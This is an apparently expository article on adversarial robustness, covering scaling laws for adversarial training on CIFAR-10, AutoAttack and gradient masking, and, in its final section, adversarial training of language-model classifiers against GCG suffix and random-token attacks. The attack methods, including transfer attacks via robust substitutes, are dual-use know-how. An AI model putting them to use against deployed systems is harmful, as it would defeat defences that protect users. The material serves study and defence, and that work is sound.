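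In 2023 a better generator produced another large gain. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training recipe but used a newer diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in a series of denoising steps. They generated five million images, kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest, and filled 70% of each training batch with them. An epoch still meant 50,000 images, so the amount of training compute did not depend on how many images they had generated. For a WideResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual width (WRN-28-10), AutoAttack accuracy after 400 epochs was:

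| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, the best checkpoint came at epoch 91, and the rest of the run, more than three-quarters of it, brought no improvement. With 500,000 generated images, this robust overfitting was gone. The first million images raised robust accuracy by nine points with no extra training compute, and the next 49 million added about one more.

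With enough images, longer training helps again, but the returns diminish. Using 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues gained 2.0 points by training for 800 epochs instead of 400, but only 0.1 by training for 2,400 instead of 2,000.

The quality of the generated images also affects robustness. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. Cutting the diffusion model to five denoising steps raised the FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.4% to 57.8%, which was still better than using no generated images. CutMix, AutoAugment and three other augmentations gave no gain over crops and flips when generated images were used.

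The group's best network, a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy.

### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues turned these trends into a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss before anyone trains it. With N for the number of weights, D for the number of training images processed and F for their FID, it is

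$$L\;=\;\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}\;+\;\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}\;+\;0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

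To fit the formula, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on generated images of seven qualities. The runs used 5 million to 100 million images and showed the network nearly all of them only once. They first fitted the constants that do not involve F to 40 runs on the best images, then the two remaining exponents to runs on three other sets. The resulting formula also predicted the losses on two sets that had played no part in the fit. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

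$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\approx\;1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Their largest network had 366 million weights and processed 500 million images, of which 300 million were unique generated ones. With their best generator, which had an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. These add up to 0.695, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 73.6% under the 40-step attack. The trained network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a point lower than under the 40-step attack, so the network did slightly better than predicted. One training image in eight was a real photograph, which may have helped.

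The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model. The factor is larger because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in an image and because adversarial training adds attack steps. Since the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are nearly equal, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much compute should go into roughly three times as many weights and three times as many images.

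By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for its data. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images and reached 71.59%. Their network also needs less than a third of the compute for each prediction. Halving a network from its optimal size raises the training compute needed to reach the same loss by only about 10%.

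Each increase in compute helps less than the last. At an FID of 1.65, each tenfold increase removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase would add about 2.4 points of robust accuracy and the one after that 1.8, and robust accuracy could never pass 83.7%. With perfect images (an FID of 0), the floor is 0.48 and the ceiling is 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict.

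They estimate that approaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. According to the formula, a run of that size would use about 3 trillion weights and 45 trillion images to sort 32 × 32 photographs into ten classes. It would be some 700 million times larger than their largest run, so small errors in the exponents would greatly change the estimate. The plateau is also uncertain. A second formula from the same team, which models data quality differently, has a floor of 0.52, and the same straight line then gives a ceiling of 86.8%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with the current method, so a better method or architecture could do better than they predict.

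An earlier scaling law shows how that can happen. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data. They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;=\;C\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

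where C is a constant. Under this law, ten times as much compute raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about five million times as much. Even with an exponent of 0.015, which would no longer round to 0.01, it would take about 30,000 times as much. Yet the 2023 network from Wang and colleagues had already passed 70% with roughly five times the compute of the largest runs in the study. It used more and better generated images, which the law does not take into account.

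Debenedetti and colleagues found that generated data, the choice of loss and the number of weights were the best predictors of robust accuracy. When they tried to reproduce a recipe from Gowal's group with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92%, even after careful checking. That difference is larger than the three points between the 2023 and 2024 records, so implementation details can matter as much as a sevenfold increase in compute.

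### Attacked images that also fool people

Changes of up to 8/255 may not always preserve an image's correct label, which would explain some of the missing accuracy on the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the originals too.

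They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. About 39% of these were deceptive, meaning that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, the object was too unclear to recognise.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
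| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images account for 7.3 of the 26.3 points between the network and a perfect score. They account for almost none of the gap between the network and people, which is about 17 points in both columns. Most of the network's errors are on images that a person can label correctly.

The human figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, so they knew CIFAR-10 and may have known what the study was meant to test. The estimate assumes that a person would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. The 96.46% is high partly because the same panel's answers decided which images to remove. The attack targeted the network, so these figures do not measure how well people withstand attacks aimed at them.

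Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human estimate of 90.46% is close to their predicted plateau of about 90%. The match is suggestive, but the human estimate depends on which images one network failed on, and the predicted plateau shifts by about three points depending on the formula. The weaker attacks used in training can also spoil images, which is a problem because the labels don't change. In one example, a ten-step attack made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, but the image was still labeled "horse".

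### What each point has cost

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 2020 and 2021 results are both from Gowal's group, as listed by Wang and colleagues. The compute figures are estimates based on 27 forward passes per image for every model after 2017. The estimate for the 2017 model assumes seven attack steps, 46 million weights and 200 epochs. The last column gives the extra compute per point of accuracy gained since the previous row.

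| Year and model | Images processed | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy | Extra FLOPs per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Mądry's group | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 44.0% | – |
| 2020, WRN-70-16 | 10 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 57.1% | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2021, with generated images | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 66.1% | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2023, Wang and colleagues | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.7% | about 0 |
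| 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 349 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.6% | about 0 |
| 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues, largest network | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.7% | 5.7 × 10²⁰ |

The compute needed to gain one percentage point of robust accuracy rose about 400-fold between the first increase in compute and the last. Between those two increases, better images and a better-sized network added 5.5 points with almost no extra compute. Each of the final two points took as much compute as about 3,800 of the ResNet-18 TRADES runs budgeted earlier. Under the scaling law, each point gained from the next tenfold increase would take nearly ten times more compute than that.

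These figures leave out the compute needed to generate the images. Debenedetti and colleagues call that compute negligible because many training runs can share one set of images. This is reasonable for their million images, but less so for 300 million when a training run uses each one less than twice on average. Generating each image takes about 20 denoising steps, and each step needs at least one pass through the generator.

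A well-funded laboratory could still afford to match the record. At the full speed of an H100 GPU, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs take about 950 GPU-hours, and perhaps 3,000 at a more realistic third of that speed. But a 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and the same number of images might not be enough.

RobustBench has changed little since. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) uses 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard at 8/255, none published after 2024, so the 2024 result is still a useful reference point in late 2026. On ImageNet at 4/255, Swin-L scores highest of the models compared earlier, at 59.6%. That is only 3.4 points above Swin-B, which has less than half as many weights. Bartoldson and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their scaling law applies to transformers and ImageNet.

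A good training recipe can improve robustness even with little compute. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and weight averaging reached 50.5% robust accuracy with at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. It beat the 2017 model by over six points with less than a tenth of the compute. The record is another 23 points higher, but it took about 11,000 times as much compute as the ResNet-18. Researchers are still finding small improvements for small models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that its added component raised a ResNet-18 from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack with negligible extra computation.

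### More ordinary data without adversarial training

Large vision models already train on billions of images, so a developer might hope that robustness comes with scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are changed. The changes included random perturbations, geometric patterns laid over the image, common corruptions and artistic renderings.

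Across the models, the attack success rate was on average 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size. The two are hard to separate because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Careful selection of the data seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did not quite match it.

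None of these attacks used the model's gradients, so the results concern unusual images more than worst-case changes. For unusual images, adding ordinary data works much like varied augmentation. It does not provide robustness to gradient attacks, and the ordinarily trained Swin-L scores 0% under AutoAttack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger language models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

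Another option is to use the extra compute when the model makes a prediction. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this made models that process both images and text much more robust, though most of the models tested were small. The gains depend on training that lets the model follow its security instructions on attacked inputs, and better results on clean data did not guarantee better results under attack.

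## Checking what was gained and what was lost

Every robust accuracy quoted so far is only as reliable as the attack behind it. Anyone judging a robust model should run several tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Measure clean accuracy on the full test set, and compare it with that of the same architecture after ordinary training.
2. Attack the model with PGD, using about 100 steps and at least five random restarts. An image counts as robust only if it survives every restart.
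3. Run AutoAttack on at least 1,000 test images.
4. Design an attack for this particular defence, aimed at whatever part of it could have made the earlier attacks fail.

The last two steps follow a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, evaluators should adapt the attack to the defence, use different kinds of attack, and check that each one has converged.

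A model that fails the PGD test doesn't need the later ones. If a model passes, its accuracy should still be slightly lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports both accuracies for a set of public ImageNet models. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. A much larger drop suggests something was wrong with the PGD attack.

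### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) identify two, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

Auto-PGD, a replacement for PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of size 2ε and checks its progress after 22% of the iterations, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps let it explore the whole allowed set before smaller steps refine the best result.

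The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the model's scores. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 10, 8 and 2, and the first is correct. Its probability is 88%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the other two classes now have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), cancels the scale:

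$$\mathrm{DLR}\;=\;-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25 before and after the multiplication. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, all with fixed settings:

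| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient away from the correct class | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Follows the gradient towards each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

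An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because each can fail badly on some model. One published CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the DLR loss. FAB did not fool another model on any additional images, while Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79% to 20%. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

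By the weighted count, testing an image that survives all four attacks takes at least as much compute as 8,800 forward passes. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, and the program drops each image once an attack succeeds, the full test takes as much compute as about 45 million forward passes, or roughly 40% of the compute for training the ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD. Testing 1,000 images takes a tenth as much compute, with a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points.

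### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, mentioned earlier as a risk of the TRADES loss, means that the input gradient no longer points towards nearby errors, even though they still exist. Saturated scores, like those in the example above, can cause it, and so can random operations inside the model. Catastrophic overfitting similarly makes one-step attacks miss nearby errors.

A simple way to check an attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change the image. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one ResNet-20 still had 16% accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack with that budget, so the attack must have been failing.

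Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a gradient attack, since the gradient should only help. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found this in networks that had gone through proper adversarial training. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with identical TRADES settings and different random seeds:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
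|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who compared the two networks by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would choose the masked one, which is only half as robust. Masking appeared in seven of ten runs with these settings (β = 3 and a batch size of 256), in all ten with β = 1, and in none with β = 6 or a batch size of 512.

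During training, a sudden rise in accuracy on attacked images, sometimes above clean accuracy, gave the problem away. Li and colleagues also tracked how far the attack was from converging. Under an L-infinity limit, for an attack that has reached the change δ with input gradient g, their measure is

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

This value is how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear. It is zero when every pixel value has moved the full distance in the direction of its gradient. In the earlier two-input example, it is 0.12 after one attack step and 0 after two. If the value rises sharply from one epoch to the next, the attack is getting stuck. Li and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs when this happens.

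### A defence that fell to an adapted attack

AutoAttack can miss masking too, especially when a defence contains unusual operations. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, seemed to give high robustness without adversarial training. It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and attaches a classifier to each of several network layers. An operation called CrossMax then rescales the classifiers' scores and keeps the third-highest score for each class.

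*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt the evidence for this defense. The model had kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and an attack that started from a blank image with "cat" as the target had produced cat-like features, as attacks on robust models often do. But Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. They also rebuilt the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

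They then improved the attack in stages, at a budget of 8/255 on 100 CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, on a copy of the model that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over many random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

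The last three rows use changes found on the simpler copy and then applied to the real model. With only 100 images the figures are rough, but sampling error cannot explain a drop of 50 points. All the techniques were already known. Anyone evaluating a model's robustness should therefore replace any operation that blocks the gradient with a smoother one and attack that version.

In an earlier version of the evaluators' own report, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes could be ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug. The evaluators now save the attacked images to disk and have a separate script check the size of the changes and the model's accuracy. The same check is worth running for any adapted attack.

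Defences that compress or add noise to the input fail in a similar way. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a compression defence that kept up to 50% accuracy when the attacker ignored it, but 0% when the attack took the compression into account. Changes made to withstand strong random noise often defeated the other defences too, so attackers did not need to know which defence they faced. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adapted attacks as complementary and accepts outside evaluations that lower a model's score.

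### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

Papers on robust models usually give clean accuracy without the figure for an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The middle columns below use only robust models for which it found a standard result with exactly the same architecture:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Most robust model: clean / robust |
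|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |

The ImageNet baselines include results from older training recipes, so the loss there may be larger than it looks. The four most robust models all use MeanSparse, which is applied after training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model with MeanSparse scores 1.6 points higher than the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained.

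The gap had narrowed by 2024, when newly published robust ImageNet models averaged 77.4% clean accuracy, up from 62.6% in 2019. Not all newer models follow this trend. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with free adversarial training at a budget of only 2/255. Their ResNet-50 had 60.6% clean accuracy, about 16 points below the standard ResNet-50 described earlier, and the best of the 36 reached 72.4%. A training method that saves compute can therefore lose much more accuracy than one would expect from the leaderboard.

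### Is the loss inevitable?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust to adversarial perturbations. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d other features is weakly related to the label, with mean ηy, where η is small, and standard deviation 1.

Let d = 3,600 and η = 0.05. A single weak feature has the right sign only 52% of the time. The average of all 3,600 has mean 0.05y and a standard deviation of 1/60, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 shifts the mean of that average from 0.05y to −0.05y, and its sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack cannot flip x₁, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right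 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can do well on both measures. The strong feature x₁ is misleading for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these right, which means going against x₁ and following the weak features. When the attacker reverses the weak features of the other 95%, those inputs look exactly like misleading inputs with the opposite label. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and now it is wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ satisfies

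$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the reliability of x₁. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%. More training data does not help, because the conflict lies in the data distribution itself.

The example assumes that no classifier is both accurate and robust. This may not hold for photographs, which people classify well despite small changes. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses a linear problem in which the true function makes no errors, even on perturbed inputs. Training selects the smallest weights that fit the data. Adding correctly labelled perturbed examples changes those weights and can increase the error on clean inputs. In this case the trade-off comes from a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training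 set grew.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that more training data can widen the gap in generalization between adversarially trained and standard models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can improve an adversarially trained model's generalization, worsen it, or do each in turn. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful.

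The training method also affects how much accuracy is lost. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method that raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, compared with standard PGD training. The best robust models on CIFAR-10 have also improved on both measures since 2017. Much of the accuracy lost in early work was therefore avoidable, but nobody has shown whether the last few points of lost accuracy are avoidable too.

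### Protection against other changes

Robustness under one norm guarantees little under another. On CIFAR-10, a model that withstands every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the standard L2 budget of 0.5. A model that withstands every L2 change within that budget is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity changes only up to about 2.3/255. Robustness to larger changes depends on the model. For example, a linear score that just withstands L-infinity changes of 8/255 also withstands an L2 change of 1.74 if its 3,072 weights are equal in size, but it fails at just over 0.031 if it relies on a single pixel value.

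Rotations lie further outside these limits, because turning a photograph slightly can move a sharp edge by a whole pixel. Unforeseen changes can even harm a robust model more than an ordinary one, as fog did on CIFAR-10 and random black pixels did on MNIST.

MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. According to *Auto-ART*, the models did worse than random guessing in the worst case, even where the average had improved. This is a severe standard because the worst case includes the strongest version of every attack. In its own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, *Auto-ART* found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness across threat models.

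Larger changes of the same kind also fool adversarially trained models. The ResNet-50 that Awad and colleagues trained at 2/255 had 31.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD at that budget, 13.2% at 4/255 and 8.2% at 5/255.

A developer can train against several threat models, but each needs its own search. With three threat models and ten steps per search, training on the worst of the three results takes (60 + 3)/3 = 21 times as much compute as ordinary training, compared with 7.7 times for one threat model. Training on all three results takes 23 times as much. Picking one threat model at random for each batch keeps the figure at 7.7, but the network then trains on each kind of change only a third as often.

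### When adversarial training lowers robustness

With very few training examples, adversarial training can reduce the robust accuracy it is meant to raise. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found this for what they call directed attacks, which remove information about the object itself, for example by blurring a moving bird or hiding it in shadow.

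They proved the effect for a linear classifier. Suppose one input value separates two classes by a distance r, and the other values are pure noise. With fewer examples than dimensions, the classifier can also use accidents of the noise to separate its training points. An attack of size ε moves every training point towards the true boundary, which makes the informative value less useful and the accidents more tempting. In the trained classifier, the ratio of the informative weight to the length of the noise weights is

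$$\frac{r-2\varepsilon}{2\gamma}$$

where γ measures how well noise alone separates the training points. With 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions and noise of standard deviation 1, γ is about 4.5. For r = 12, ordinary training gives a ratio of 1.33, and training with ε = 4.5 gives 0.33. Under an attack of size 4.5, ordinary training then leaves about 98% accuracy and adversarial training about 69%. The adversarially trained classifier reacts less to the attack, but it makes so many more errors of its own that it loses overall.

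Clarysse and colleagues saw the same pattern in pretrained networks classifying water birds and land birds. Adversarial training against motion blur lowered robust accuracy with 20 training images and raised it with 50. Early stopping did not remove the effect. Under ordinary L2 and L-infinity limits, adversarial training helped even with few images, so the risk applies mainly to visible changes such as blur, shadow and occlusion. Before using adversarial training against such changes on a small dataset, a developer should check that it beats ordinary training under the same attack.

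### Robust models as a tool for attackers

An attacker without access to a model can attack a substitute and hope that the altered images fool the real target. Awad and colleagues found that robust models make better substitutes. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 using four small networks, each in a standard and a robust version, and tested the results on eight larger architectures. The table shows the average accuracy of the targets, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

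| Substitute | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Switching to a robust substitute lowered robust targets' accuracy by 35 points, but standard targets' accuracy by only 6. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on the same visible parts of an object, such as a bird's head and legs, so a change that disrupts those parts fools many networks. Standard networks rely more on fine textures that differ from one network to another.

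The conditions favoured the attacker. The attack budget was eight times the one used to train the robust models, and those models had fairly low clean accuracy. The effect may be smaller at budgets closer to the one used in training.

Withholding a robust model does little to reduce this risk, because anyone can download one from RobustBench. Evaluators can also use these public models for a quick extra test, by altering images to fool one of them and then trying those images on the model being evaluated. This attack never uses the evaluated model's gradients, so gradient masking cannot block it.

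## Adversarial training of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. An attacker can change a pixel value by any small amount, but can change a token only by replacing it with another from the vocabulary.

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. The gradient points towards an embedding that would raise the loss, but usually no token has that embedding. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to guess which tokens might raise the loss, and has to run the model on each guess to check.

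### The price of one attacked text

The standard gradient-guided attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a short string of tokens to the text, usually at the end. At each iteration, it uses one gradient to list promising single-token swaps, tries a sample of them and keeps the best.

With a sample of 128 swaps, one iteration takes 128 forward passes for the trials and the equivalent of 2 more for the gradient. The weighted count then gives:

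| Attack | Forward passes per example |
|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD on an image | 20 |
| GCG, 8 iterations | 1,040 |
| GCG, 64 iterations | 8,320 |
| GCG, 128 iterations | 16,640 |

Each forward pass also takes more compute. A model with 1.3 billion weights needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to process a 300-token email, roughly 700 times as many as ResNet-18 needs for a CIFAR-10 image.

If a developer ran a new attack of 8 to 64 iterations on every training text, training would take about 350 to 2,800 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with a factor of 7.7 for ten-step PGD on images. Adversarial training on text therefore has to reuse attacks.

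### Training in rounds

The most detailed public study of such training is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues. They turned open models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers by replacing the final layer. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and checking whether two passwords match.

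The attacker could add any ten tokens to the end of the text. The added tokens look like gibberish to a person and don't change the correct label.

Each round of training worked as follows:

1. Attack 200 training texts with GCG, using the current weights, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the clean training set. Once the pool is large enough to allow a choice, favour recent attacks and those with a high loss.
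3. Train on these 1,000 texts.
4. Make the next round's attack slightly longer, rising from 8 iterations at the start of the run to 64 at the end.

The pool of attacks grows because a fixed set soon stops exposing errors. Each round adds new attacks aimed at the model's current weights and keeps the old ones, whereas the adversarial training loop for image models discards its attacks after every update.

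Even with reuse, the attacks account for almost all the computation. At 8 iterations, attacking 200 texts takes 208,000 forward passes, while training on 1,000 texts takes the equivalent of 3,000 forward passes. A round therefore needs about 70 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same number of texts. At 64 iterations, it needs about 560 times as much.

On several tasks, the success rate of a 128-iteration attack fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training, by which time each model had been trained on at most 1,000 attacked texts. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

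Accuracy on clean text stayed the same or improved, whereas most robust image models lose accuracy on clean images. This is probably because a string of gibberish after an email is unrelated to whether the email is spam, so a model can learn to ignore it without losing useful information.

The protection also covered BEAST, a weaker attack that the models had not trained on, but the protection depended on where the attacker put the tokens. When Howe and colleagues inserted them 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small models kept less. Training did not reliably protect any model when the tokens came at the beginning. A threat model for text therefore has to specify the position of the change as well as its length.

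### Random tokens or targeted tokens

The same experiments also directly compare random and targeted training. In the Random Token attack, the program adds ten random tokens to the input and runs the model, drawing ten new tokens each time until the prediction is wrong or the tries run out. This already goes beyond random augmentation, which adds tokens without checking whether they cause an error.

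Random changes are more dangerous to a text classifier than to an image classifier. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a random attack 500 tries per film review. It fooled three undefended classifiers on 73% to 98% of the reviews, compared with 97% to 99% for GCG. Thousands of small random pixel changes mostly cancel out, but replacing ten tokens makes a few large changes, and some combinations fool the model. The number of tries also matters, because if only one draw in 200 fools the model, 500 draws will include a success 92% of the time. Augmentation would seldom hit such a combination, since it uses one random draw per copy without checking whether it fools the model.

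Training on random tokens gave only partial protection against GCG. In experiments by Howe et al., it lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped large models less. They argue that small models benefit from mere exposure to odd prompt endings, whereas large models need harder examples to improve.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the published data from these runs against a target fixed in advance, that GCG with 128 iterations should succeed on at most 10% of texts. On spam detection, all 16 GCG-trained runs (two at each of eight model sizes) met the target. After random-token training, no model met it on any of four tasks, and the attack's lowest success rates were 15% to 35%.

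A shortage of computation doesn't explain the difference. For the smallest model, the random-token schedule allowed 250 rounds with 1,024 to 2,048 tries per text, or up to about 77 million forward passes. The GCG schedule had 60 rounds and needed about 56 million. The comparison favours GCG training in one way, because GCG was also the attack used for testing. But the GCG-trained models also resisted BEAST, so their robustness wasn't limited to GCG.

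### What happens as models grow

Without adversarial training, larger language models are not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more FLOPs to reach a given level of robustness. Howe and colleagues therefore call them more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. Canale concludes from the same data that scaling helps. The two conclusions are compatible because Canale and Howe's group compare the computation with different things.

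Canale added up all the computation a model needed to reach the 10% target on spam, including the attacks, and fitted a power law in the number of weights N:

$$\text{training compute needed}\;\propto\;N^{0.60}$$

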